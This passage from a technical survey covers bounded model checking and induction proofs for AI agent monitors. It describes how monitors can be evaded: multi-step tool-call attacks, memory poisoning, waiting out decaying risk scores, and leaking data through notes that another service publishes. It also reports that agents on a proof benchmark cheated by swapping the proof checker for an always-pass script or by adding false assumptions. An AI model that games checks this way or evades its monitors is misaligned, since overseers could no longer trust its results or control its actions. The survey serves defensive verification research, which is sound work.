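A likely reason for these results is that the programs treat all objects of one kind alike. The code that removes an item from a tree has no special case for the hundredth node, so a small tree can exercise the same logic as a large one. If code does treat the hundredth object differently, checking only small instances can miss errors in that logic.

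### An attack that needs only two honest participants

Security protocols provide the other classical example. The public-key protocol of Needham and Schroeder is meant to let two computers confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message for it, and a secret key to decrypt such messages. Each also picks a *nonce*, a random number for a single run. If $A$ starts a run with $B$, the main messages are

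$$
\begin{aligned}
1.\quad & A\to B:\ \{N_A,\,A\}_{K_B}\\
2.\quad & B\to A:\ \{N_A,\,N_B\}_{K_A}\\
3.\quad & A\to B:\ \{N_B\}_{K_B}
\end{aligned}
$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the nonces and $\{m\}_{K}$ is the message $m$ encrypted with the public key $K$. When $B$ gets its nonce back, it concludes that it is talking to $A$, since only $A$ could have decrypted the second message.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) models one initiator, $A$, one responder, $B$, and an intruder. The intruder can intercept, replay and forge messages, and is also an ordinary user of the network. The model checker FDR found that after only eight events, $B$ could accept a session with $A$ although $A$ had never tried to contact $B$.

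The trace begins when $A$ contacts the intruder. The intruder decrypts the message and sends its contents to $B$ under $A$'s name. $B$ encrypts its reply for $A$, so the intruder cannot read the reply but can forward it to $A$ as its own. $A$ then decrypts $B$'s nonce and sends it to the intruder, who uses it to complete the run with $B$. The protocol had been public for 17 years when it was broken, and the literature included an incorrect proof that it was secure.

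This supports the small-scope hypothesis, since two honest participants with one run each were enough to expose a fault that experts had overlooked. But the result also depended on which participants the model let $A$ contact. If $A$ could have contacted only $B$, the search would not have found this trace, however many runs it covered.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding $B$'s name to the second message, and FDR found no attack on the repaired version in the same small system. Larger systems could still have been vulnerable, because more runs might give the intruder more information, and the same agent might act as initiator in one run and responder in another. Lowe therefore proved by hand that if any system running the repaired protocol had an attack, the small system would have one too. Together, the search and the proof cover systems of every size.

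For this protocol, Lowe's proof replaces the first three premises. It does not justify stopping at two participants in a different protocol, which would need its own proof. In a later paper, Lowe repeats that a search that finds no attack covers only the small system modeled, and gives conditions under which a result extends to larger systems.

### A small instance can have a long counterexample

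The number of objects in an instance and the number of steps in a run are limited separately, and a fault may need few objects but many steps, or the reverse. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes such a fault in DynamoDB, a data store that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. An engineer had tested the production code with simulated message losses, duplications and reorderings, run long stress tests on real hardware, and written detailed informal proofs. He then specified the design in TLA+ and checked it with the model checker TLC on a cluster of ten machines.

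TLC found that the system could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recovery steps interleaved with other processing. The shortest trace showing the fault had 35 high-level steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it, and the engineer was convinced that more of the same work would not have found it. According to the article, Amazon's engineers had seen many combinations of events at least as complicated. Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests per second in the same period, so even very rare combinations had many chances to occur.

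The engineers still relied on small instances, and they checked one complicated part of the algorithm on an instance they considered large enough to give high confidence. The case therefore does not refute the small-scope hypothesis as a claim about the number of objects. It is evidence against applying the hypothesis to the number of steps, because a search of the same model that stopped after 16 steps would have found no violation. The deadlock that Xia and colleagues found among seven agents writing a survey paper took 97 steps.

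### Constants that delay a violation

The constructed agent shows how a single constant in the code can postpone a violation. From here on, let $w$ be the number of calls that the monitor remembers. The shortest violation consists of one `read_private`, $w$ notes that push this entry out of the list, and one `send`. The first violation therefore occurs at call

$$1+w+1=w+2.$$

A monitor that remembers five calls fails at the seventh, and one that remembers 50 fails at the 52nd. The larger window blocks more sequences, but checking every sequence of up to 51 calls would reveal the fault only in the smaller monitor. Random testing would almost certainly miss the larger monitor's fault too, since only one of about $6.5\times10^{24}$ sequences of 52 calls violates the rule.

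Other constants and stored values have the same effect. The quota example in this table extends the report workflow in which Shivakumar and colleagues' agent needs six events for its first message and two for each later one. The other examples are invented.

| Cause | Faulty design | First violation |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | The monitor allows 20 messages but counts attempts in one byte, which returns to zero after 256 | The 257th attempt |
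| Quota | The rule permits ten messages but the policy permits 11 | Event 26 |
| Retries | The code skips the reviewer's approval after three failed attempts | The fourth attempt |
| Memory | The monitor forgets private reads at the end of a session, but the agent keeps its notes | The second session |

Retries can also expose a fault without any unusual constant, as when a coordinating agent stops after $N$ messages and never reads message $N+1$.

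Memory that persists between sessions makes it unclear where a run begins. If every search starts with an empty memory, the model excludes all violations that depend on something stored in an earlier session. A developer can search across several sessions, which takes many more steps, or let the memory hold any permitted content at the start. Starting with any permitted content keeps the search short but may produce false alarms, because some of that content could never arise.

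As a conversation grows, earlier instructions make up a smaller share of the prompt, and the surrounding code may replace them with a summary. The agent may then make a call at step 200 that it would have refused to make at step 5. This drift delays violations in tests of a real language model, but not in a model of the agent that allows any call at any time, because that model already includes the same call at step 5. Drift matters for a bounded search only if the model of the agent assumes that the language model follows its instructions, or if the monitor's decisions depend on the changing context.

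This distinction helps determine whether the small-scope hypothesis transfers to agents. Constants in the code around the language model are an obstacle because they make the code treat the 51st call differently from the first. The length of the model's prompt doesn't matter when the search ignores the prompt. Published work on agents appears to offer no measurement of $q$ comparable to the one for data structures, so a developer cannot assume 90 percent.

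Developers can still use small cases by shrinking the system's constants. If the 50-call monitor has a setting for the length of its list, a developer can set it to two and find the violation at the fourth call. The same flaw exists at both lengths, so the developer can use the short counterexample to work out the longer one for the real system. However, related limits must shrink together. If the surrounding code ends every run after 40 calls, the 50-call monitor is safe because no run reaches the 52nd call. Shrinking the list to two while still allowing runs of 40 would introduce a violation that the real system doesn't have. Finding no violation in the shrunken version also proves nothing about the original without a separate argument that the two behave alike.

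### Harm spread over several calls

Violations that consist of many harmless-looking steps can seem to be a problem for bounded checks. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 483 cases in which a malicious user leads an agent through two to six tool calls. Each call appears harmless by itself except the last, where the harm becomes apparent. Across eight agents, the attacks succeeded in 91.2 percent of cases on average, and in more than 90 percent for all but one agent.

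The success rate measures how often the agent made the last call, because the earlier calls were already in its history when each test began. The attackers also had full information about the tools and data, and Li and colleagues found that attackers without it succeeded much less often. The agents included GPT-4.1, from 2025, and current ones may respond differently. A new safety instruction in the agent's prompt cut the success rate by up to 28.8 percentage points at the first attempt, but this protection wore off when the attacker adapted.

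*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of long attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 simulated environments. Its five attack types include chains of tool calls; memory poisoning, in which harmful content stays in the agent's stored memory and affects a later task; and objective drifting, in which many small influences gradually change the agent's goal. In these tests, agents remained highly susceptible, and defences designed for a single exchange did not reliably carry over to long attacks.

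Defences that consider the whole conversation do better. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, gave three small language models a trained component that summarises the risk in the conversation before each action. Attacks succeeded less than 8 percent of the time, compared with about 20 to 34 percent against the strongest competing defence. But these rates were measured on test cases, so an attacker who can try many variations may still find one that works.

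A bounded search includes a chain of calls because the tools permit that order, however innocent each call looks, so it doesn't depend on recognising bad intentions. It reports the chain as a violation only if two conditions hold.

The property must describe the joint effect. In one of the examples in *STAC*, three routine file operations destroy the only copy of an important document. A rule that no call may delete the original by name would not cover this properly, since it would block useful tidying and still permit the loss of the last backup. A better property is that at least one copy of every protected document exists at all times. In a model that tracks copies,

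$$\Box\ \forall d\in D:\ \mathrm{copies}(d)\ge 1,$$

where $D$ is the set of protected documents. This is a safety property, and any trace that ends with no copy violates it, whichever tools the agent used. The model also needs to record that an archive contains the document. If it treats the archive as an unrelated file, the count of copies is wrong.

The chain must also fit within the bound. With 20 tools, there are 64 million sequences of six calls, and a computer that tries a million per second can check them all in about a minute. If each tool has ten possible arguments, there are $6.4\times10^{13}$ sequences, and the same computer would need about two years. Merging sequences that reach the same state can greatly reduce this number if the state records only which copies exist.

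*STAC* shows that short chains of calls can do serious harm, which is a good reason to search all short chains. It does not show that a bound of six is enough for agents. Li and colleagues set the range of two to six calls when they designed the benchmark, so its cases provide no estimate of how many harmful chains are longer in practice.

### Bounds compared with real runs

The known lengths of violations vary widely. They are also measured in different units, since one high-level step in a design may correspond to many operations in the running system.

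| Violation | Length of the trace |
|---|---|
| Cases in *STAC* | 2 to 6 tool calls |
| Constructed monitor that remembers five calls | 7 calls |
| Attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol | 8 events, then the false acceptance |
| Data loss in DynamoDB | 35 high-level steps |
| Constructed monitor that remembers 50 calls | 52 calls |
| Deadlock in the survey-paper task | 97 steps |

A bound of 16, the largest Anand and colleagues used, would include the first three and miss the others. Checking up to 16 calls also covers only the beginning of a Codex turn with hundreds of tool calls, and a conversation can have many turns.

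However, the ratio of 16 to 300 doesn't indicate how much risk the gap carries. One run of 300 calls may return to the same few states repeatedly, so a short search can already include everything relevant that happens in it. Another may fill a quota or push an important entry out of a list at its 200th call.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes *time horizons*, which measure how long a skilled human takes on tasks that an AI agent completes with a given success rate. They can't replace a count of steps, because an agent might finish an eight-hour human task with 40 calls or with 4,000, depending on its tools and how often it retries. To compare a bound with actual use, a developer needs to measure the runs in the agent's own logs, in the same units as the search. The longest runs matter more than the average because delayed violations occur in them.

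### Choosing the bound

In practice, the available computing time often determines the bound. Reinhard notes that the rapid growth in the number of states usually limits bounded model checking to small inputs. A bound chosen this way gives no reason to think that the search went far enough.

A better starting point is the code, where a developer can list every window, counter, quota, retry limit and queue size that affects a decision, then choose a bound that lets a run go past the largest. The run also needs room for the steps before the count starts and after it ends, which is why the constructed monitor requires $w+2$ calls rather than $w$. Limits can also combine within one run. If an agent may send five messages and retry each one three times, a run can contain 20 attempts before it uses up both limits.

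The bound should also cover the longest workflow the agent is allowed to complete, plus at least one forbidden action afterwards. For Shivakumar and colleagues' report agent, this means eight events rather than six. If the surrounding code caps the length of every run, that cap is the natural bound.

After a clean result, the developer should increase $k$ and count the new states the search reaches at each step. Once a further step reaches no new state, longer runs cannot reach one either. For the constructed monitor, the checker can describe a state by whether the agent has read private data, how many calls ago it last did so (as long as that read is still in the list), and whether it has just broken the rule. With a list of 50 calls, there are 53 states. Starting from the initial state, each additional step reaches exactly one new state until the violation at call 52. A search that stopped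 at call 30 would have found no violation, but its last step would have reached a new state, a clear sign that it stopped too early.

The number of states can keep growing without a violation being near. For example, if the model stores the total number of notes, each added note creates a new state, even if nothing depends on the total. The developer should remove such details from the state before using the number of states to choose a bound.

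A developer can then test the chosen $k$ by seeding faults, a method also used for data structures. The developer can raise a quota by one, remove an approval, or shorten the monitor's memory, and check whether the search finds the resulting violation. Some of the faults should take effect only after the largest counter or window has run out. If the search misses one of these, $k$ is too small for faults of that kind.

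## When a bounded check covers runs of every length

A developer can extend a bounded guarantee to runs of any length in four situations, each of which depends on a condition that can fail in practice. The model may have so few states that a search to a certain depth visits them all. A proof by induction may show that no single step can break the rule, however many steps came before it. The agent may follow a fixed workflow graph that a program can search completely. Or the surrounding code may stop every run at the bound, so no run exceeds it.

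### Completeness thresholds

Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, in *Completeness and Complexity of Bounded Model Checking*, explain that a completeness threshold, the depth at which a clean search settles the question for every length, exists for every model with finitely many states and every rule written in linear temporal logic. For simple safety properties it is easy to describe. Let $d(s)$ be the number of steps on the shortest path from the start to state $s$. Then

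$$k^{*}=\max_{s\ \text{reachable}} d(s)$$

is a threshold. If the model can reach a bad state at all, it can do so within $k^{*}$ steps, so a search to that depth finds it.

The model of the constructed agent with the five-call list needs just eight states if it records only how long ago the last private read was, because after five newer calls a sixth makes no difference.

| State | Fewest calls needed to reach it |
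|---|---|
| No private read yet | 0 |
| Private read was the last call | 1 |
| One call since the last private read | 2 |
| Two calls since | 3 |
| Three calls since | 4 |
| Four calls since | 5 |
| Five or more calls since | 6 |
| The agent has just leaked data | 7 |

The developer can work out the threshold without knowing whether there is a leak. Seven of the states are free of leaks, and a shortest path to a leak visits each of them at most once, because returning to a state would only make the path longer. Such a path has at most seven steps, so searching up to seven calls is enough. The search finds the leak here, but if it had found nothing, the monitor would have been safe in runs of any length.

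The threshold depends on what each state in the model records. If a state records the full list instead of the time since the last read, the threshold rises to 11, because the agent needs 11 calls to reach a list whose oldest entry is a `send` made after a private read.

A checker that stores the states it visits, such as TLC, doesn't need to calculate the threshold, because it stops when it finds no new states. A SAT solver doesn't list states, and checking whether a shorter path exists takes a more complicated formula than an ordinary SAT solver accepts. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, describe a simpler test, which checks whether the model has a *loop-free* path of $k$ steps from the start, meaning one that never visits a state twice. If it has none, every reachable state lies fewer than $k$ steps away.

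This test can require a far deeper search than necessary. Suppose an agent can overwrite a 20-bit field with any value in one call. Every value is one call away, but a loop-free path can visit all 1,048,576 of them. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) states that the gap between these two lengths can be exponential in the number of state variables, and that finding the longest loop-free path is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. According to *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, the number of reachable states is always an upper limit. However, 100 yes-or-no variables can produce $2^{100}$ states.

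For the rule that something good eventually happens, the right bound is the length of the longest loop-free path, because Clarke and colleagues report that the search may have to go that far to find a looping counterexample.

### Thresholds for data sizes and numbers of agents

A program that accepts lists of any size has infinitely many states, so a threshold on the number of steps may not exist. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, define a separate threshold for input size. This threshold is a set of sizes, and if the program is safe for every size in the set, it is safe for all sizes.

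One example is a loop over an array with $s$ entries, numbered from 0 to $s-1$. The counter $i$ runs from $L$ to $s-R$, and each pass reads entry $i+Z$, where $L$, $R$ and $Z$ are constants. In one faulty version, $i$ runs from 0 to $s-2$ and each pass reads entry $i+2$. With an array of size 1, the loop never runs, so a check limited to that size finds no error. With size 2, the loop runs once and tries to read entry 2, which doesn't exist.

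A short calculation shows which sizes are enough. The loop runs only if $s\ge L+R$, and it then reads entries $L+Z$ to $s-R+Z$. A read falls outside the array if

$$L+Z<0\quad\text{or}\quad s-R+Z\ge s.$$

The second condition simplifies to $Z\ge R$, so neither condition depends on $s$. Checking any one size of at least $L+R$ therefore answers the question for every size.

A similar argument may apply to an agent's monitor. If the monitor's code uses a transfer's amount only to compare it with 10,000, testing one amount at or below 10,000 and one above it is enough to cover all amounts. The argument fails if the code also adds up the day's transfers, because many small transfers can then have an effect that a single one doesn't.

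A threshold for one limit doesn't remove the others. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, consider a program that handles both an array and a list. Once they know that checking arrays of size 2 is enough, they can skip the other array sizes and use the time to check lists of up to 15 items instead of 10, but the guarantee for lists still stops at 15. Their results cover only simple programs that loop over arrays without allocating or freeing memory, and they derived the thresholds by hand.

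For some distributed algorithms, one search depth is enough for any number of participants. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) describes a procedure that tries one depth after another until a solver confirms that the current depth is enough for all values of the algorithm's parameters. The procedure may never finish, but it did for the survey's benchmarks. A similar result for agent protocols would let checks such as TraceFix's cover any number of agents instead of a fixed number.

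### Proof by induction

The constructed monitor fails because private reads drop out of its list. A simple repair is to replace the list with a flag $f$. The monitor sets $f$ to 1 when the agent reads private data, never resets it, and blocks every `send` while $f=1$.

To prove that this works, let $v$ become 1 if the agent ever sends something after a private read. The state is now $(r,f,v)$, starting at $(0,0,0)$, and the rule requires $v=0$. A proof by induction has to show that the rule holds at the start and that no single step leads from a state with $v=0$ to one with $v=1$. Every run is the starting state followed by some number of steps, so these two facts would cover runs of any length.

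The rule holds at the start, but the induction step fails. Suppose $r=1$, $f=0$ and $v=0$. The flag is off, so the monitor allows a `send`, and $v$ becomes 1, which breaks the rule. The monitor can never have $r=1$ and $f=0$, because a private read sets both together, but the induction step must cover every state that satisfies the rule, including those no run can reach. Reinhard describes this as a general difficulty of deductive proofs, which often have to cover impossible executions too.

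The solution is to prove a stronger condition that excludes the impossible state:

$$\mathrm{Inv}:\quad v=0\ \wedge\ (r=1\Rightarrow f=1).$$

This is an *inductive invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Only four cases need checking.

| Proposed call | What happens if $\mathrm{Inv}$ holds beforehand |
|---|---|
| `read_private` | $r$ and $f$ become 1, and $v$ stays 0 |
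| `note` | Nothing changes |
| `send` with $f=1$ | The monitor refuses it, so nothing changes |
| `send` with $f=0$ | $r$ must be 0, so the message is allowed by the rule and $v$ stays 0 |

The repaired monitor is therefore safe in runs of every length. Agenra's simulation certificates use the same reasoning for pairs of policies.

Induction also reveals the fault in the original monitor. The corresponding invariant would be that if the agent has read private data, the read is in the list. A `note` breaks this condition when the read is the oldest of five entries. A run can reach that state in five calls, so this time the failure points to a real fault. A failed induction step doesn't show whether the state is reachable, so the developer needs to search from the initial state to find out.

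### k-induction

Inventing an invariant can be difficult. Sheeran and colleagues describe a variant called *k-induction*, which uses several consecutive steps instead. For a property $P$, the developer checks that $P$ holds in the first $k$ states of every run, then proves that $k$ good states in a row always lead to another:

$$P(s_0)\wedge T(s_0,s_1)\wedge\dots\wedge P(s_{k-1})\wedge T(s_{k-1},s_k)\ \Rightarrow\ P(s_k).$$

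With $k=1$ this is ordinary induction. Checking the first $k$ states is a bounded check to $k-1$ steps, so a developer who has already searched that far without finding a violation has completed one of the proof's two parts.

For the repaired monitor, a larger $k$ alone doesn't help. From the impossible state with $r=1$ and $f=0$, the agent can write any number of notes, which change nothing, and then send. Sheeran and colleagues exclude such paths by requiring all the states on a path to be different. The proof then succeeds with $k=2$, and the developer doesn't have to think of the condition $r=1\Rightarrow f=1$. It succeeds because the impossible state can be reached only from itself, so no path can have two different good states before a leak.

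With this restriction, k-induction can prove every true safety property of a finite model for some $k$. But the formula has to compare every pair of states on the path, and the necessary $k$ can be too large for a solver. Sheeran and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most of their hardware examples needed only a small $k$.

### A proof for an agent framework

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used induction to verify PocketFlow, a small framework that runs language-model workflows. They modeled the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represented the language model as a procedure without a body, which may return any of four types of action at any time. The constructed model makes the same assumption about its three tools.

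The proof covers three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, use only tools on an approved list, and take another step only while a counter is below its limit. Moon and Varshney describe an abstract system that follows these rules, then prove that each step of the framework's model corresponds to a step of that system. By induction, every recorded event follows the rules, whatever sequence of actions the language model produces.

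Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny accepted every final proof in four runs on two workflows, one for reading files and one for answering questions from retrieved documents. Checking took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the framework's code. Finding the proofs took much more computation, between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run.

Part of one result was vacuous because a rule applied to every entry in an empty list, which made it true no matter what the agent did. The template for the rules didn't match the document workflow, and the language model left one of the template's fields empty when it had access to the framework's code. The specification still passed three automatic quality checks, including one meant to detect vacuity. Without access to the code, the language model used the field for the workflow's own data, and the rule was not vacuous.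 Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each rule applies to something that can happen, which is similar to Agenra's search for useful states.

The guarantee also assumes complete mediation, meaning that every relevant effect of the agent passes through the verified code. It depends on how narrow the actions are too, because the rules would exclude very little if one action could run any shell command. Two of the three rules concern single calls and the third concerns a counter, so the example doesn't show how hard it is to prove rules about combinations of calls. The theorem does allow such rules, because a policy can depend on the system's state.

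### How well language models find such proofs

*TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find inductive proofs for realistic systems. The agent receives a TLA+ model and a property, and must either write a complete proof that the proof checker TLAPS accepts or produce a counterexample.

One task concerns etcd, a data store whose servers elect a leader for each numbered term. The property to prove is that no two servers lead in the same term. It isn't inductive on its own because it leaves out votes. The successful proof adds that every leader has votes from a majority and that each server votes for at most one candidate per term. Any two majorities share a server, and that server voted only once in the term, so any two leaders in the same term must be the same server.

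The evaluation used 70 properties from 12 specifications and gave each agent three attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, at its highest effort setting, proved 31 properties (44.3 percent), and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. All three rounds together cost about \$329 for Sol and \$1,086 for Astra. The smaller GPT-6 Luna proved seven at its highest setting and none at lower ones. Cheng and colleagues remove tasks that have become too easy, so agents would probably do better on something as simple as the flag monitor.

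Of 2,068 failed attempts across all the models, 1,455 ended with an incomplete proof, often because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant. A good invariant can also save a lot of work. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proof for two properties of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, and proved neither. Astra proved both after it treated recorded votes and certain messages still in transit as claims of support for a leader.

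Some agents tried to cheat, one by replacing the proof checker with a script that always reports success and another by adding a false assumption from which any statement can be proved. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the model and the property read-only and recheck each proof in a fresh environment. A developer who asks an agent to verify its own monitor would need the same precautions.

Working towards a proof can also reveal errors outside the limits of an earlier search. Previous model checking of a MongoDB specification had used only one router, the component that passes a transaction's requests to the database. An agent found a violation in which one transaction uses two routers with different read times, so a deeper search with one router would never have found it.

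### Searching a whole workflow graph

Many agents follow a graph set by the developer instead of choosing freely among their tools. The nodes are steps such as language-model calls, tool calls and human approvals, and the edges determine which step can come next. Even a graph with loops has finitely many nodes, so a search can cover paths of every length.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, extract these graphs automatically from code written for four agent frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. They turn each rule into a small automaton, as Schneider did for his monitors, and search the pairs $(n,q)$ of a workflow step $n$ and an automaton state $q$. If the graph has $N$ steps and the automaton has $Q$ states, there are at most

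$$N\times Q$$

pairs to visit. The largest search in their test workflows had 24.

In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them. The search reports the path to the dead end. A test would reveal the problem only if it included a normal-priority email.

The researchers tried the tool on 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that the agent could never reach, one had a wrongly labelled decision step, and one had a tool step with no declared tool. Ten had no human approval step, although some of these were low-risk and arguably didn't need one. The researchers included defects on purpose, so the results show what the tool can detect but don't measure how common the defects are. The search also found a missing review step that ten random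 runs of the same workflow did not reveal. On artificial graphs of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds.

The result holds for the real agent only if the graph is accurate. The search treats every conditional branch as possible, so it may report paths that the actual conditions rule out, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens. If a framework changes the graph during a run, the developer has to check the new graph. For LangGraph, the tool recognises human approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it can misclassify approval steps with other names.

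The rule also has to state the right requirement. The basic approval check tests only whether the graph contains a human step anywhere. A stricter optional check requires one on every path to a sensitive tool, which is what a deployer would normally want. One of the example policies requires `approve` to come after `deploy`, so an agent can comply by deploying software first and getting approval later.

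This method suits agents with a fixed workflow. For an agent like Codex, which can choose any tool at each step, the graph would be little more than a loop between a language-model step and a tool step. The search would allow every order of tool calls, so a rule about order would hold only if the verification model included a monitor that enforces it.

### Stopping every run at the bound

The remaining option is to cap the length of every run at the bound. With a cap of six proposed calls, even the constructed agent's original monitor is safe. The cap can be proved separately, like the step counter in Moon and Varshney's model.

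However, this works only if nothing dangerous carries over from one run to the next. It could fail if the agent's notes survive when a run ends but the monitor's list starts empty again.

| Run | Proposed call | Monitor's list beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_private` | Empty | The agent reads private data |
| 1 | `note` | read | The agent saves the data in its notes |
| 2 | `send` | Empty | The monitor allows the leak |

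This leak takes three calls instead of seven. The cap can make leaking easier because each restart empties the list. A bounded check of single runs would find this leak only if the model could also start with $r=1$ and an empty list.

The flag monitor would fail in the same way if a new run reset its flag. The restart would produce $r=1$ and $f=0$, the state the invariant excludes. To keep the proof valid, the developer can store the flag with the notes or erase both at the end of each run.

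In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) study this problem in agents that work unattended in a loop, repeatedly finding tasks, carrying them out and saving the results. Common safeguards reset after each iteration, but the agent's memory persists. They prove that if everything a monitor observes looks the same during an attack as during normal work, it will flag attacks exactly as often as harmless runs, however sophisticated it is. The constructed monitor, for example, observes an empty list and a `send` whether the notes contain medical data or the time of a meeting, so it has to treat both messages alike.

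Even rare failures accumulate over many iterations. If a safeguard fails with probability $\varepsilon$ in each iteration, and the failures are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $N$ iterations is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

With a failure rate of 5 percent per iteration, the probability of at least one failure exceeds one half after 14 iterations. Wu and colleagues point out that this result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent, which may not hold if the same weakness causes every failure.

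A safeguard that carries information forward but lets it fade has a weakness similar to that of the five-call list. Suppose a monitor gives a suspicious event a risk score of 0.9, multiplies the score by 0.8 after each iteration, and blocks sensitive actions while it is above 0.5. After three quiet iterations the score is 0.46, and the attacker can continue. That wait is the same however long the agent runs. Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, stops the score from fading once the agent has clearly violated certain rules, such as those that protect its memory.

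In the LoopHarness paper's tests, the defence reduced the success rate of attacks that exploit persistent state to 0.1 percent, compared with 88.4 to 97.6 percent for other defences. It still completed 96.9 percent of the target tasks in runs without an attack. The paper also proves a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions that doesn't grow with the number of iterations. This guarantee is weaker than an inductive safety proof, which allows no violations.

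### What a cap costs

A cap stops long tasks whether or not they are dangerous. Shivakumar and colleagues' report agent needs six events to deliver one report, so a cap of five events would prevent every message, correct or wrong. A coding agent may need hundreds of calls, and a search to that depth is feasible only if many sequences lead to the same states. In that case, the search may reach its completeness threshold without a cap, which would make the cap unnecessary.

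Stopping a run can also cause harm. The calendar agent might move a meeting and reach its cap before it tells the participants. If the user starts another run to finish the job, the agent needs a record of what it has done, which brings back the problem of data that persists between runs. A shorter cap makes such restarts more frequent.

Wu and colleagues always report both how often attacks succeed and how many harmless tasks the agent completes, because a system that refuses everything would block every attack. A developer can judge a cap similarly, by counting how many legitimate runs in the agent's logs would have finished within it. Limiting only the dangerous calls would interfere less with ordinary work, but it doesn't replace a limit on the whole run, because the constructed agent could still leak at the seventh call even if it could send only one message per run.

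For this agent, the flag is a better repair than the cap. It takes one bit of storage, allows runs of any length and blocks only the messages the rule forbids.

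## Violations the model leaves out

The proof for the flag monitor covers runs of every length because the monitor blocks every `send` after a private read, but the deployed agent can still leak private data with its second call.

Suppose `note` writes to a shared folder, and another service publishes everything in that folder on a company web page. The agent reads a medical appointment and mentions it in a note, which the service then publishes. The agent never proposes a `send`, so the monitor has nothing to refuse.

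The proof is still valid. It shows that no run of the model contains a `send` after a `read_private`, and this run contains no `send` at all. A bounded check of up to six calls would also correctly find no violation, and a larger bound wouldn't help, since the leak takes only three steps. The proof and the check both miss the leak because `note` changes nothing in the model but puts text on a web page in the real system.

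### Adding the missing action

To find the leak, the developer has to add the publishing service to the model. Let $p$ be 1 if the folder holds a note that the agent wrote after a private read. The model doesn't record what notes contain, so it treats every such note as private. A new step, `publish`, can happen at any time because the service runs on its own schedule.

The developer has to change the property too. So far, $v$ becomes 1 only when the agent sends something after a private read. If the developer adds `publish` without changing the rule for $v$, the checker again finds no violation, because publishing a note doesn't count as one. Once $v$ also becomes 1 when the service publishes while $p=1$, the search finds a counterexample.

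| Step | $r$ | $f$ | $p$ | $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `read_private` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `note` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `publish` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One repair is to make the monitor refuse `note` as well as `send` while $f=1$. The invariant becomes

$$v=0\ \wedge\ (r=1\Rightarrow f=1)\ \wedge\ p=0.$$

No step can put a private note in the folder, because the agent can write notes only before its first private read. But the agent can no longer take notes on anything private, which makes it useless for some tasks. A less restrictive repair is to move the notes to a folder that the service cannot read. The proof then depends on that folder's permissions, which an administrator could change without changing the agent.

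### From the model to the system

Let $\rho$ be a run of the real system with at most $k$ steps, and $|\rho|$ the same run as the model would describe it. Let $M$ be the model, $P$ the checked property and $Q$ the requirement that the deployer actually cares about. A clean check shows that the real system is safe within the bound only if three statements hold for every such run:

$$|\rho|\in\mathrm{Traces}_{\le k}(M),\qquad \mathrm{Traces}_{\le k}(M)\subseteq P,\qquad |\rho|\in P\Rightarrow\rho\in Q.$$

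The checker proves only the middle one, that all the model's traces within the bound satisfy the property. The developer has to support the other two with evidence about the real system.

The model must allow every run that the system can produce. This requires two premises:

- The model includes every result and failure that a tool can return.
- The deployed code behaves as the model describes.

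A run that complies with the property in the model must also be acceptable in reality. This requires four more:

- Every relevant effect passes through the monitor (complete mediation).
- Each tool does only what its declaration states.
- The labels on data are right.
- The property expresses the intended requirement.

The two groups need different evidence. A developer can translate logs of real runs into the model's terms and check whether the model allows them. If the model doesn't allow a run, either the model lacks an outcome or the code differs from the model. This comparison would not reveal the published note, because the log contains only a read and a note, and the model allows both. Somebody has to look at the web page to find that leak.

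### Runs that the model does not allow

Models of tools often leave out awkward failures. Suppose that in the model of a mail tool, either the message goes out, or the tool returns an error and nothing goes out. A real mail server can accept a message just before the connection drops, so the tool returns an error even though Alice has received the report. If the application restores the agent's permission after an error, the agent can send the report again. The model contains no run with two deliveries, because an error in the model always means nothing went out.

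Agenra's bounded search relies on this premise, as Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can gather evidence for it by causing failures, for example by cutting the connection before, during and after each call, or by returning late and malformed replies. The model should include each result. If it is unclear whether an outcome can occur, including it is safer than leaving it out, since an impossible outcome can at worst cause a false alarm.

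The deployed code can also differ from the code in the model. Shivakumar and colleagues warn about agent frameworks that call the monitor through a callback, a function run before each tool call. If the framework logs the monitor's refusal as an error and then runs the tool anyway, the proofs about the monitor's decisions still hold, but its refusals have no effect. Agenra's search and monitor share the same Lean functions, but the proofs don't cover the separate Python code that translates the policy and has to run exactly the call that Lean approved. TraceFix had a wider gap because its monitor didn't enforce the order of steps that the model checker had assumed.

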